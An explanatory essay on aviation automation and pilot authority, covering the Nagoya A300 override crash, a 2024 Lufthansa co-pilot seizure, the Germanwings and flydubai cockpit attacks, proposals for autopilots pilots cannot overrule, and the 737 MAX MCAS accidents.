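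In the parts of the recording that the commission could make out, the captain never clearly told the co-pilot to disconnect the autopilots. When he first said "disengage it", they were off, and the commission thought he most likely meant go-around mode. Some accounts overstate what he said, including the University of Bielefeld's *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*, which says he repeatedly told the co-pilot to disconnect the autopilot.

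The NTSB put more weight on the design. It found that Boeing and Douglas autopilots disconnected in several ways when a pilot opposed them, at any altitude and in any mode, and that only the A300 and A310 appeared to lack a warning that the tailplane was moving. It concluded that such a warning, or an autopilot that disconnected when the pilot applied force against it, would probably have prevented the accident.

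Airbus left the protection out below 400 feet because a pilot who bumped the column during an automatic landing in fog could disconnect the autopilot with too little time to recover. That reason does not apply to flight 140, whose crew overrode the autopilots well above that height.

Responsibility for training is harder to assign to one side, because China Airlines used Airbus's syllabus and rented simulators. The co-pilot's instructor in France had ticked an item on misusing the autopilot in a go-around, but the commission could not find out what the co-pilot had been taught. The captain trained in Bangkok, where his course checklist lacked the item. Taiwan's authority said that when a pilot overrode the autopilot in the Bangkok simulator, the tailplane moved with the pilot's push instead of against it. If so, pilots who practised this there would have learned that they could override the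 autopilot by pushing.

The commission listed twelve causal factors without ranking them, including the crew's poor coordination, the captain's late takeover, the missing warning, the unclear manual and the failure to make the modification mandatory. According to Ladkin, France's investigators disagreed with parts of the report. Flight International reported that Taiwan's authority claimed Airbus had failed to tell customers about the modification. The commission's record of the bulletin's arrival contradicts that claim but supports the complaint that Airbus did not explain how urgent the change was.

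China Airlines admitted in July 1996 that its pilots' errors had contributed to the crash, but also pointed to design flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline Admits Error in Deadly 1994 Crash* (1996). The Japan Times' *China Airlines officials again avoid charges over 1994 crash* (2001) reported that prosecutors had twice decided not to charge four of the airline's senior officials. In December 2003 the Nagoya District Court ruled for 236 plaintiffs and ordered the airline to pay about 5 billion yen. The airline did not appeal, according to The Japan Times' *CAL won't appeal crash redress ruling*.

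The earlier incidents are the best evidence that design mattered. Four crews made essentially the same mistake in nine years, so the failings of one crew or airline cannot fully explain it. But the pilots of flight 140 also had 31 seconds in which either could have pressed a button, and for most of that time the tailplane had not reached its limit or had only just reached it.

### The rule on override today

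In August 1994 the NTSB asked the FAA for three changes on the A300 and A310: training on the danger of opposing the autopilot, an autopilot that disconnected in every mode and at every altitude when a pilot applied force to the controls, and an alert whenever the tailplane moved, whatever had commanded it. The French order that month gave airlines two years to complete the 1993 modification, while a US order in November allowed 60 days. The NTSB remained worried about the gap below 400 feet, and in March 1996 Airbus changed the system so that a push of 45 pounds or a pull of 100 pounds would disconnect the autopilot below that height too, according to Ladkin.

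The FAA also rewrote section 25.1329 of the US regulations, the general rule for new airliner designs. Paragraph (l) now prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls. The European rule, CS 25.1329, follows the same scheme. Neither rule explicitly requires disconnection, but under the official guidance an autopilot should disconnect when the force is strong enough to show that a pilot means to overpower it. A manufacturer that chooses another design has to show that it is safe. Under the guidance, the autopilot also must not build up a dangerous amount of trim when a pilot applies a lighter force, below the disconnection threshold, for a long time.

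The rule requires a light and sound that promptly warn each pilot when the autopilot disconnects and are distinct from all other cockpit warnings. It also requires displays and controls that minimise confusion about modes.

"Potential hazard" has no numerical definition, but the rule limits the transient that a disconnection may cause. A transient is a disturbance in the aircraft's path that neither the pilot's inputs nor the weather explain. In normal conditions, it must be no more than minor, so the crew can handle it easily. In rare or abnormal conditions, it may be significant, which can reduce safety margins and even injure people, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

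### Applying the rule to flight 140

The co-pilot was already pushing when the autopilots engaged at 11:14:18. Under today's guidance a determined push should disconnect them, and the commission believed that his would have exceeded the 15-kilogram threshold of the 1993 modification. If his push had exceeded it at once, the tailplane would still have been near 5.3 degrees when the warning sounded. The crew would have been too high, with more thrust than they wanted, but the aircraft would have been close to trim. If he had reached the threshold gradually, the tailplane would have moved further, though probably not to its limit.

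If he had pushed with slightly less force than the threshold, the 1993 modification would not have helped, because it depended entirely on force, and the autopilots could have gone on trimming. Paragraph (l) would still apply, so a manufacturer would have to limit the trim or show that an alert and a crew procedure dealt with the danger in time.

The disconnection at 11:14:49 shows why a warning is not enough. The crew heard it, but it indicated only that the autopilots were off and nothing about the tailplane. The aircraft did not lurch, and for a few seconds the nose dropped because the column moved a little more freely. Based on those seconds alone, the transient might have seemed minor. The danger appeared when the co-pilot relaxed his push slightly and alpha floor added thrust. The captain then held the column fully forward and still could not stop the nose rising, which is a hazardous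 result by any reasonable reading of the rule.

Paragraph (l) applies only when an autopilot is engaged, but a tailplane can also move out of trim without one, as happened in two later Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *Report on the incident on 24 September 1994 during approach to Orly*, by the French accident investigator BEA, describes another case, five months after Nagoya. The captain of a Romanian A310 had disconnected the autopilot but left the automatic thrust on. After the crew extended the flaps, the thrust levers moved forward by themselves, and the crew pushed the column to keep the nose down. The thrust then dropped to idle, and the tailplane moved from 3.9 to 13 degrees nose-up in 12 seconds. When the thrust increased again, the nose rose to 60 degrees and the aircraft stalled. The crew regained control about 800 feet above the ground, and none of the 186 people aboard was hurt.

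## Lufthansa A321, 2024: an unconscious pilot alone at the controls

On 17 February 2024, the co-pilot of a Lufthansa Airbus A321 had a seizure 36 seconds after the captain left for the lavatory. For about ten minutes, the aircraft flew over Spain with 205 people aboard and no pilot in the cockpit able to fly it. The co-pilot pressed a rudder pedal with roughly the force that disconnects the autopilot, but the autopilot stayed on and nobody else was harmed. Unlike the crews of the two 1994 flights, who knew they were holding the controls, the co-pilot was unconscious. CIAIAC's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), the official Spanish investigation, reconstructs the flight from its recorders and gives times in UTC, an hour behind local time.

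### Ten minutes in the cruise

The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, flying from Frankfurt to Seville with the autopilot and autothrust engaged. The co-pilot, aged 38, was the pilot flying, and the captain was monitoring and handling the radio. They had just discussed the weather, and the captain thought the co-pilot was able and alert. The captain left the cockpit, and the door closed behind him at 10:31:30. At 10:32:06 the voice recorder began to pick up sounds that the investigators attributed to a sudden and severe incapacitation. Over the next 46 seconds the co-pilot's limbs struck or pushed controls above him, at his feet and beside him.

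| Time (UTC) | Involuntary input | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:32:15 | Overhead button switches off SEC 3, one of seven flight control computers | Spoilers 1 and 2 stop working; a caution and a fault message appear |
| 10:32:19 | Force on the right rudder pedal, reaching 488 newtons | Aircraft rolls 5° and turns 2°; the autopilot corrects both; a "stop rudder input" warning appears |
| 10:32:29 | Weather radar knob between the seats | Radar changes mode and stays there for the rest of the flight |
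| 10:32:49 | Knob on the audio panel | The Morse signal of a radio beacon becomes audible |

Only the pedal disturbed the flight path. The autopilot did not need SEC 3, which moves some of the spoilers and is a backup for controlling the elevator and tailplane. The autopilot continued to follow the programmed route and made the next turn on time.

The aircraft's sensors had therefore picked up evidence that something was wrong with the pilot. But the rudder warning is meant for a pilot who is making a mistake and can stop. It went off in a locked cockpit where the only person was having a seizure, and the captain did not know about it until he came back to the door.

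Air traffic control came close to noticing. At 10:34:51 a controller called the Seville flight three times to hand it over to the next sector and got no reply. Forty seconds later he contacted that sector just as another Lufthansa aircraft was calling it. The controller there mistakenly addressed the other aircraft by the Seville flight's callsign, so the first controller assumed the Seville flight had checked in. Controllers had no further radio exchange with the flight until the captain was back in his seat.

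### The locked door

The captain returned at 10:39:27 and entered the standard code, which sounds a chime so that a pilot inside can unlock the door. When nothing happened, he thought he had mistyped it or the co-pilot was busy. He tried up to five times, and a flight attendant called the cockpit on the intercom. At 10:41:52 he entered the emergency code, which sounds a more noticeable alert and unlocks the door after a delay, unless someone inside sets a switch to LOCK.

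Twelve seconds later, before the delay had run out, the co-pilot opened the door himself. He was pale, sweating and moving strangely. He later remembered flying over Zaragoza and then being treated by the cabin crew and a doctor, but nothing in between. He could respond to an alert and open the door, yet he was plainly unfit to fly. A device that only checked whether the pilot could press a button might have passed him at that moment.

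The delay could have been much longer. In notes on a copy of the report, the engineer Dieter Scholz points out that the radar knob the co-pilot turned is close to the door switch. If the co-pilot had knocked that switch to LOCK, the emergency code would not have opened the door.

The captain took control, radioed at 10:43:51 for a descent and headings to Madrid, and landed about 20 minutes after deciding to divert. CIAIAC traced the collapse to an undetected neurological condition, though a doctor travelling as a passenger had suspected a heart problem. The co-pilot had passed his medical examination without restrictions nine months earlier. Spain's aviation safety agency told the investigators that an examination could have revealed the condition only if he had already had symptoms.

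### Why the autopilot stayed on

A pilot normally disconnects an A321's autopilot with a button on the sidestick, but moving the stick firmly enough also works. The co-pilot did neither. The autopilot also disconnects if a pilot moves a rudder pedal more than 10 degrees from the rudder's trimmed position. According to CIAIAC, this takes 450 to 500 newtons of force while the autopilot is on, and the co-pilot applied 488.

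The system responds to how far the pedal moves, so the autopilot most likely stayed engaged because the pedal stopped a little short of 10 degrees. *A321, en-route, northeast of Madrid Spain, 2024*, an online summary of the case, overstates the margin. It states that disconnecting the autopilot would have taken a much higher force, which the investigators' figures contradict. Scholz put the outcome down to "a lot of luck". The investigators counted the autopilot as one of the barriers that prevented an accident, but noted that it was not certified for that purpose.

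They also searched the European Central Repository, the EU's database of safety reports, and found three other flights on which a pilot was suddenly incapacitated and involuntarily pushed the controls. The autopilot disconnected on two of them. Both pilots were in the cockpit each time, and the healthy one took over at once. Four cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that an airline cannot count on the autopilot staying engaged.

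Regulators have good reason to let force on the controls disconnect an autopilot, because the China Airlines crash at Nagoya showed what can happen when it does not. But force alone does not show whether the pilot means to take over. If the pilot is unconscious and alone, a hard push can switch off the only thing controlling the aircraft. Raising the force threshold would help in the Lufthansa case but make matters worse in the Nagoya one.

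In *Cyber Safety and Security for Pilot Assistance*, a set of slides on work by the avionics maker Honeywell for NASA, Driscoll says that a machine replacing an incapacitated crew would need authority over many systems besides the flight controls. A dying pilot may fall on the stick or flail and hit something else, as the A321 co-pilot did when he switched off a computer from the overhead panel. Driscoll judges such a machine too invasive and expensive to retrofit to existing aircraft, and warns that it could itself become a single point of failure.

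### A second person in the cockpit

Lufthansa once required a flight attendant to step into the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. It dropped the requirement after concluding that it did not make flights safer, and in 2024 it required only that one pilot stay seated and alert. CIAIAC thought that having a flight attendant there did have a benefit. A flight attendant could have seen the seizure, raised the alarm and opened the door, which would have prevented most of the ten minutes without a conscious pilot at the controls. The investigators recommended that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) tell airlines about the case so that they could reassess the risk of leaving one pilot alone. According to Fox News' *Lufthansa flight flew 10 minutes without conscious pilot, investigation reveals* (2025), Lufthansa said it was aware of the report.

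EASA went further than the investigators had asked. In 2015, after a pilot locked out his captain and crashed, it recommended keeping two people in the cockpit, but from 2016 it left the choice to each airline's risk assessment. EASA's *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), a bulletin issued that May, cites the Lufthansa flight and restores the 2015 recommendation. It adds that incapacitation remains very unlikely, and that experience in countries that require two people, including the United States, China and Japan, supports the policy.

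According to the bulletin, the second person should operate the door, avoid distracting the pilot or touching the controls, and know when and how to call for help. A flight attendant with more than a year at the airline can fill this role but should not sit in a pilot's seat. The bulletin also contains two suggestions that closely fit the Lufthansa flight. Airlines should specify when a pilot should not leave the cockpit, for example around a handover between controllers, and how the remaining pilot should be set up, including whether to wear the shoulder straps.

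None of this is mandatory. An airline may leave one pilot alone if it can show its national authority that this is equally safe. The assessment must consider how well the aircraft resists unintended control inputs, and the 488 newtons would make the case harder to argue for the A321. The bulletin also asks for cabin crew training only in *obvious* incapacitation. That would have been enough for a seizure, but a flight attendant is unlikely to notice that a pilot has quietly stopped following the descent.

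### How pilots detect incapacitation in each other

CIAIAC found 287 reports of pilot incapacitation in the European database between 2019 and October 2024. In the vast majority, the pilot had recognised the problem and told the crew. When a pilot collapses without warning, a colleague in the next seat usually sees it. For example, Argentina's accident investigator, JST (2024), reports that the captain of a JetSmart A320 fainted during the descent to Córdoba in July 2022, and the first officer took over and landed.

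Subtle incapacitation is harder to spot. Harper, Kidera and Cullen studied it in United Airlines' simulators in the early 1970s. In the best-known trials, captains pretended to become subtly incapacitated at a set point on the final approach, in poor weather and visibility. About a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground because the co-pilot did not take control. The co-pilots had working instruments and a second set of controls, but there was no clear moment at which they were expected to take over from the captain.

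Transport Canada advises the co-pilot to act after two failed challenges, which is known as the two-challenge rule. ICAO's medical manual calls it the "two communications" rule and specifies an *appropriate* response, so a pilot who says "yes" but keeps descending has failed the challenge. Under this rule, the co-pilot can act without first making a diagnosis.

The Lufthansa co-pilot had no colleague in the cockpit to challenge him. The controller called three times without an answer, but silence on the radio can have an ordinary cause, such as a wrong frequency. The silence that met the captain outside the door could also have had an ordinary cause, and he took almost two and a half minutes to go from the standard door code to the emergency one.

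### How often pilots become incapacitated

The available figures differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. CIAIAC collected several of them.

| Pilots and period | Cases | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US airlines, 1993–98 | 39, or 0.045 per 100,000 flight hours | Pilots unable to perform any flight duty |
| UK professional pilots, 2004 | 40 among 16,145 licence holders, or 0.25% a year | Incapacitations and sudden deaths, including those off duty |
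| Australia, 2010–14 | 23 a year; about 1 in 34,000 flights by large airliners | Reported occurrences, including laser strikes |
| Spain, ten years to 2024 | 30, or 3 a year | Excludes fatigue, fumes and lasers |

If the Australian flights lasted two hours on average, their rate would be more than 30 times the American one. The rates differ so much because the two counts define incapacitation differently. Australia counts an upset stomach that sends a pilot to the cabin, while the US study included only pilots who could do nothing at all. In two anonymous surveys of more than 3,000 airline pilots in total, about 30 per cent said they had been incapacitated in flight at some time, and stomach and bowel trouble accounted for 58 per cent of the cases. Complete loss of function is much rarer, making up 20 of the 127 incapacitations in British public transport flights between 1990 and 1999.

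Seizures like the Lufthansa co-pilot's are rarer still. A 2019 study for EASA used an assumed annual risk of 0.05 per cent, or five seizures a year among 10,000 pilots. Pilots spend about a twentieth of the year in the air, so the study's estimate was one in-flight seizure every four years in a group that size.

### The 1% rule

Licensing authorities have to decide whether a pilot with a known illness, such as treated heart disease, may keep flying. Many use the 1% rule, which lets a pilot fly in two-pilot operations if the risk of sudden incapacitation is no more than 1 per cent a year. This limit derives from a target of no more than one fatal accident from this cause in a billion flight hours.

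A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so 1 per cent a year is about one in a million per hour. The calculation then assumes that an incapacitation is dangerous only near the ground, during take-off, the first part of the climb, the approach and landing. Those phases take up about a tenth of a typical flight. Finally, it assumes that the second pilot fails to take over safely once in 100 times:

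1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per hour

British pilots in 2004 were well inside the limit, at 0.25 per cent, as Driscoll notes. The weakest number is the 1/100 chance that the co-pilot fails. If co-pilots failed as often as they did in the United Airlines trials, about one time in four, there would be one accident in 40 million hours. Those trials tested the hardest kind of incapacitation on crews who had no two-challenge rule, so one in four is too pessimistic for today's airlines. But real flights give some reason to think the original calculation is too optimistic. It implies that one incapacitation in 1,000 ends in an accident, whereas the US study found two accidents on 47 affected flights. Both were non-fatal, and two events are too few to give a reliable rate.

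When one pilot is alone, the 1/100 factor no longer applies, because there is no second pilot at the controls to take over. If one pilot were alone for every take-off and landing, the risk would rise a hundredfold, to one in 10 million per hour. European rules require both pilots to be at their stations during those phases, so the main concern is the cruise. There the 1/10 factor is also doubtful, because the calculation treats the cruise as safe partly on the assumption that a healthy pilot has plenty of time to take over, and a pilot behind a locked door may not have that time.

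With one pilot alone, the risk of an accident is the one-in-a-million hourly chance of incapacitation, multiplied by the time spent alone and by the chance that the aircraft has an accident before help arrives. During a ten-minute absence, a pilot at the 1 per cent limit has about a one in six million chance of becoming incapacitated. At the British average, the chance is about one in 20 million. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so an event like Lufthansa's should happen occasionally even with healthy pilots, and whether it ends in an accident depends largely on the autopilot.

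A flight attendant in the cockpit cannot fly the aircraft and so does not restore the 1/100, but could shorten the time without a conscious pilot from ten minutes to perhaps one. Leaving one pilot in charge for the whole cruise would lengthen the time that pilot is alone from minutes to hours. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA's research could not sufficiently show that one-pilot operations in present cockpits are as safe as two-pilot operations.

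## Germanwings 9525 and flydubai 1073: when a pilot means harm

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, alone in the cockpit of an Airbus A320 over southern France, set the autopilot to descend and kept the captain locked out until the aircraft hit a mountainside, killing all 150 people aboard. The autopilot stayed engaged and worked correctly, as it did during the Lufthansa co-pilot's seizure nine years later, but it had no information about why the Germanwings co-pilot wanted to descend.

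### The selected descent

The French investigator BEA found that the Germanwings co-pilot had selected an altitude of 100 feet, thousands of feet below the ground ahead. The autopilot did not check this altitude against the terrain and began an ordinary descent. The aircraft hit the mountain about ten minutes later. Controllers called repeatedly but got no answer. A terrain warning sounded in the last half minute, but only the co-pilot could act on it, and he intended to crash.

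BEA concluded that the co-pilot had acted deliberately while suffering from a mental disorder. Several doctors had treated him, and none had alerted the authorities or his employer. BEA's recommendations dealt mainly with medical confidentiality and with the fear of losing their licence and income that stops ill pilots from reporting their condition. It did not recommend changing the autopilot or the cockpit door.

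The reinforced cockpit door was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Hindustan Times' *Flydubai cockpit attack*, the FAA ordered the operators of more than 6,000 aircraft to fit reinforced doors by April 2003, and ICAO's international standard followed that November. The designers assumed that an attacker would come from the cabin, so they gave whoever was in the cockpit final control of the door. Philip Baum, an aviation security specialist, thinks this choice was harmful. He told the Guardian, as reported in enikos.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο εκ νέου οι όροι για την ασφάλεια του πιλοτηρίου*, that pilot suicide had killed more people on commercial aircraft since 2001 than terrorism had. In most of those cases, he added, the people who could have helped were locked out of the cockpit.

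### Flydubai 1073

Flydubai flight 1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, left Dubai for Tel Aviv on the morning of 30 September 2026 with 174 passengers and six crew. Khaleej Times' *UAE investigation finds flydubai co-pilot tried to carry out terrorist act* (2026) reports the first official findings. Saudi Arabia's interior ministry said on 1 October that the co-pilot had assaulted the captain and that both men were injured. Two days later the attorney-general of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said the co-pilot had also tried to take control of the aircraft.

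WAM's *UAE Attorney-General announces updates on investigation into the flydubai flight FZ1073 incident* (2026) reports a longer statement from 9 October, in which prosecutors allege that the co-pilot had planned to crash into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport. A pilot assigned to the return flight was near the cockpit, saw its door opening and closing repeatedly, and went in. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers restrained the co-pilot and rescued the captain, Smit Machchhar. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then took control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. This account replaces early reports, listed in Khaleej Times' *Flydubai investigation* (2026), that an Israeli plumber helped land the aircraft.

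Berman (2026), in *Flydubai pilots who took control of plane were there*, cites a report by Israel's Channel 12 that the second crew was aboard because the first would have exceeded its permitted hours by flying both legs.

All this comes from prosecutors, not from a court or a safety investigator. According to Xinhua's *UAE says flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Israel's Ben Gurion Airport* (2026), the suspect confessed in his lawyer's presence and said he had acted alone, but the prosecutors are still looking for accomplices. India has opened its own case because the captain is Indian. Khaleej Times' *India sends mutual legal assistance request to UAE* (2026) reports that Indian investigators were still waiting for documents from the UAE on 20 November. Reuters' *UAE says Omani flydubai co-pilot planned suicide attack on Tel Aviv flight* (2026) cites unnamed sources for a separate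 Saudi safety investigation, which is the most likely to explain how the aircraft behaved.

What started flydubai 1073's dive, who ended it and whether the autopilot was on are all unconfirmed. On the day, The Straits Times' *Cockpit brawl sparks mid-air emergency on Israel-bound flydubai flight* (2026) cited data from Flightradar24, a website that tracks aircraft by their radio signals, showing a fall of nearly 4,300 metres (about 14,000 feet) in less than 30 seconds. Reuters later put the fall at 16,000 feet in 30 seconds. The Associated Press, as quoted by Hindustan Times, reported that most of the rudder tore off on the way down. The timing is also uncertain. The Indian case file puts the dive at 9:21 Dubai time (8:21 in Tabuk), but Tabuk's airport put the distress call at 8:44.

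Accounts also differ on how help reached the captain. The prosecutors describe a pilot using the access code, whereas The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar's heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety* credits the injured captain with unlocking the door. Both accounts may be true. If the captain had to open the door, everyone's survival depended on whether he could reach the lock while badly wounded.

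The airline's checks had found nothing against the co-pilot, who had a licence and a certificate of good conduct and had passed the required screening. An earlier report that Oman Air had taken him off flying duties because of his beliefs remains unconfirmed. Royal Air Maroc, which prosecutors list among his employers, says he only trained there and that it turned him down for a job. Israel has since tightened its vetting of foreign crews and its rules on their nationality, according to Arab News' *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September pilot crash attempt*.

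### Automation that a pilot cannot overrule

The narrowest proposal is an autopilot that cannot be set to descend into the ground. Airliners already carry a map of terrain heights for their ground warnings, and the autopilot could check every selected altitude against it. On the Germanwings flight, it would have rejected the selected altitude of 100 feet. The pilot could still disconnect the autopilot and fly into the ground by hand, so a complete version would also have to work in manual flight and take control shortly before impact, as the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system does. An airliner's version would have to allow landings on runways, which are close to airport terminals, and a crew with failed engines may need to land in a field or a river.

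Other designs would give control of the aircraft to someone on the ground. Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars, can technology secure flights* describes an "uninterruptible autopilot" that Boeing patented in 2006. It would detect a security breach, cut off the cockpit controls and give a certified pilot on the ground command over an encrypted satellite link. No airliner has it. Berendsen, in *Single-pilot operations*, explains that the idea has become easier to carry out because the cockpit controls on a fully fly-by-wire aircraft are only electronic input devices, so a system could disable them and substitute commands from elsewhere. Berendsen, a Lufthansa captain who opposes the idea, calls the result a passive cockpit.

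A lock-out could also run entirely on board the aircraft. Its software would classify the pilots as unfit, then fly to an airport and land without accepting input from the cockpit. This proposal for airliners is in effect emergency autoland that the pilots cannot switch off. Small aircraft already have emergency autoland, but on the Cirrus jet that Berendsen describes, the pilot can take back control by pressing the autopilot button.

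There is a serious case for these designs because screening cannot reliably find a pilot who hides his intentions. The Indian Express points out that a psychological assessment of pilots at hiring shows only their state at the time, later medical examinations look mostly for physical illness, and the usual tests screen for instability, not ideology. Payne and Plucinska (2026), in *Airline chiefs say can't fully guard against rogue pilots after flydubai attack*, report that airline executives concede the difficulty.

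Having a second person in the cockpit is also only a partial safeguard. It might have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who acted once he was alone. On flydubai 1073, the second person was the captain, and he was attacked. The relief pilots, one of whom led the rescue, were aboard only because of a limit on working hours. A system installed in every aircraft would not depend on who was aboard, and it would already be inside the locked cockpit.

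Automatically overriding a pilot who flies toward terrain would have some precedent. Airbus's envelope protection already blocks some commands outright, and few people would defend a pilot's right to stall an airliner. Supporters can reasonably ask why a computer that may block a dangerous angle of attack should not also block a descent into a mountain.

Whether someone on the ground could intervene also depends on the speed of the descent. A fall of 16,000 feet in 30 seconds averages more than 500 feet a second, fast enough to take an aircraft from 35,000 feet to sea level in little over a minute. A pilot on the ground might have had time to understand and stop Germanwings 9525's ten-minute descent. Someone watching flydubai 1073 from another country would have had to notice the dive, rule out an innocent explanation such as an emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure, and take over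 within seconds. In practice, only an onboard system that acted without a human decision could respond that fast.

### Who decides which side is compromised

Driscoll, whose slides for NASA examine machines able to replace a crew, argues that a system meant to overrule a suicidal pilot cannot have authority only when the pilot is suicidal. If the pilot has the last word in normal flight and the machine has it when the pilot is hostile, either the pilot or the machine must decide which situation applies. A hostile pilot given that decision will claim to be healthy. If the machine decides, it already has final authority on every flight, because it can remove the pilot whenever it classifies him as a threat. Final authority therefore has to rest with the same party in all situations, and to stop a hostile pilot, that party has to be the machine.

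A machine that can overrule a hostile crew must also be safe when it is itself faulty or hijacked. If the crew can switch off a corrupted machine, they can also switch off a working one, so no design protects the aircraft against both a hostile crew and a corrupted machine. Driscoll describes the two cases as mutually exclusive, and adds that protecting against a hostile crew creates the danger of a hostile machine.

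A hostile operator could also crash an aircraft from the ground. Driscoll argues that ground operators may be more likely to turn hostile than a cockpit crew, since they would not die in the crash, and that one of them could destroy several aircraft. A second ground crew could guard against this if both had to agree before either could act, but then the aircraft would be left without help if either crew or its link failed. If each crew could act alone, help would be more dependable, but one hostile crew could still cause a crash. As Driscoll puts it, two of anything can provide availability or integrity but not both. Choosing integrity means paying for two independent ground crews to replace one cockpit crew, although they could divide their time among several aircraft.

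The equipment would also be elaborate, and some of the systems it would have to take over have no safe default. A circuit breaker must open to stop an electrical fire but stay closed to power vital equipment, so a device that overrides it has to determine which is needed. The machine would need at least four separately protected units and three independent communication paths to survive even one computer fault that looks different to different parts of the system. Driscoll expects it to meet the standard for flight controls, a failure rate of one in a billion.

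Berendsen's argument is strongest against designs that judge people. A ground operator who removes a pilot, or software that classifies the pilot as hostile, must decide who is compromised, and both can be wrong. Berendsen imagines a pilot who wakes to find his aircraft descending towards a country he has good reason to avoid. When the pilot asks for control, the system replies that it has detected his incapacitation. Berendsen also doubts that anyone could test all the judgements artificial intelligence (AI) might make about a person's emotional state.

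A system that prevents collision with terrain can apply the same rule whether the pilot is murderous, confused or unconscious, without having to determine which. Its narrow authority can be settled in advance, as Driscoll requires. However, it needs correct information about the aircraft's height, position and surroundings.

### Ground links and keys

Remote control also gives attackers a way into aircraft that previously offered almost none. Berendsen says that conventional airliners physically separate the flight electronics from the passengers' entertainment network, and that pilots can reject false data sent to them. An aircraft that accepts steering commands from outside loses both protections. He expects each flight to use at least three ground stations, for departure, cruise and arrival. Each station would be easier to break into than a cockpit in flight and could control many aircraft,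 so an attacker could target a whole network instead of one cockpit.

People already impersonate air traffic controllers on the radio. Driscoll counts 18 such cases in Britain in 1999 and several a year in the United States. Today the pilot can question a strange instruction. Encryption would keep most impostors out of a remote-control link, but someone must hold the keys, and The Indian Express says no regulator has been willing to decide who that should be.

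Flydubai 1073 shows how hard that would be. The aircraft was Emirati, the captain Indian and the suspect Omani. Most of the passengers were Israeli, and the attack took place in Saudi airspace, though Saudi Arabia has no official relations with Israel. Both countries sent fighter jets towards the aircraft. Any of these governments could have claimed an interest in controlling it, and some would not have trusted others with the means to do so. Driscoll adds that countries differ in their laws on importing encryption, and that encrypting and decrypting each command takes time, a delay that may matter when the pilot is steering from the ground.

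A remote link that pilots cannot cut would also conflict with fire safety. Berendsen notes that a crew must be able to isolate an aircraft's electrical systems, including its broadband antenna, after a fault or fire. But a hostile pilot could use that ability to cut the link.

### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, software acted against a healthy crew. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) kept moving the tailplane to push the nose down.

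Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, and tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack was already high. MCAS worked only while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle was too high, it moved the tailplane nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees in just under ten seconds.

MCAS took its measurement from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. When that sensor gave a false high reading, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The pilot could interrupt it and trim back with the switch on the control wheel, but each time the pilot released the switch, MCAS acted again five seconds later if the reading was still high. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped nose-down trim, but Boeing had bypassed that cut-out for MCAS. As at Nagoya in 1994, the tailplane moved against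 the pilot's elevator, but this time the movement was nose-down and no autopilot was engaged.

Pilots did not know MCAS existed because Boeing had left it out of their manual, with the FAA's agreement, and out of the short computer course that qualified 737 pilots for the MAX. An alert meant to warn of disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft because Boeing's supplier had tied it to an optional display. The FAA was also poorly informed. An early safety assessment gave the limit of MCAS's movement as 0.6 degrees, about a quarter of the final figure. Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted movement within a few seconds. In a January 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

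The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft from Bali to Jakarta with the same fault. A newly fitted sensor read about 21 degrees too high, a stall warning shook the control column, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit's spare seat and didn't have to fly or work the radio, helped the crew deal with the problem. They used two switches between the seats to cut electrical power to the tailplane's trim, then trimmed with the hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

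The captain's written report described faulty speed and altitude indications but did not mention the stall warning or the two switches, so the next crew lacked the information they most needed. Their captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the co-pilot. The co-pilot made shorter corrections, and the aircraft soon dived into the sea.

By the time of the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the FAA had told pilots to use the switches. The crew did, but take-off thrust was still set and the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the hand wheel against the air loads. They apparently restored the electrical power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators blamed MCAS. American and French investigators agreed about its role but said the report should have covered the crew's management of the aircraft more fully.

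The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading and can never move the tailplane further than a pilot can counteract with the column alone. The FAA also required simulator training. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The act also made the FAA re-examine its assumptions about how quickly pilots respond.

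### Weighing the two kinds of accident

MCAS was less powerful than the proposed lock-outs because pilots could stop it for good with two switches, if they knew to use them and acted early enough. The Bali crew survived by doing so. With an autopilot that nobody could disconnect, they could not have stopped the system from acting on a false reading.

Supporters of stronger automation can fairly answer that the fault was poor engineering and had little to do with who held final authority, since nobody designing a lock-out today would rely on one sensor or hide it from pilots. But comparing several sensors is an incomplete safeguard. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao froze in the same position. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was working correctly, and envelope protection put the aircraft into a descent. The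 pilots stopped it by switching off part of the system that supplied the data.

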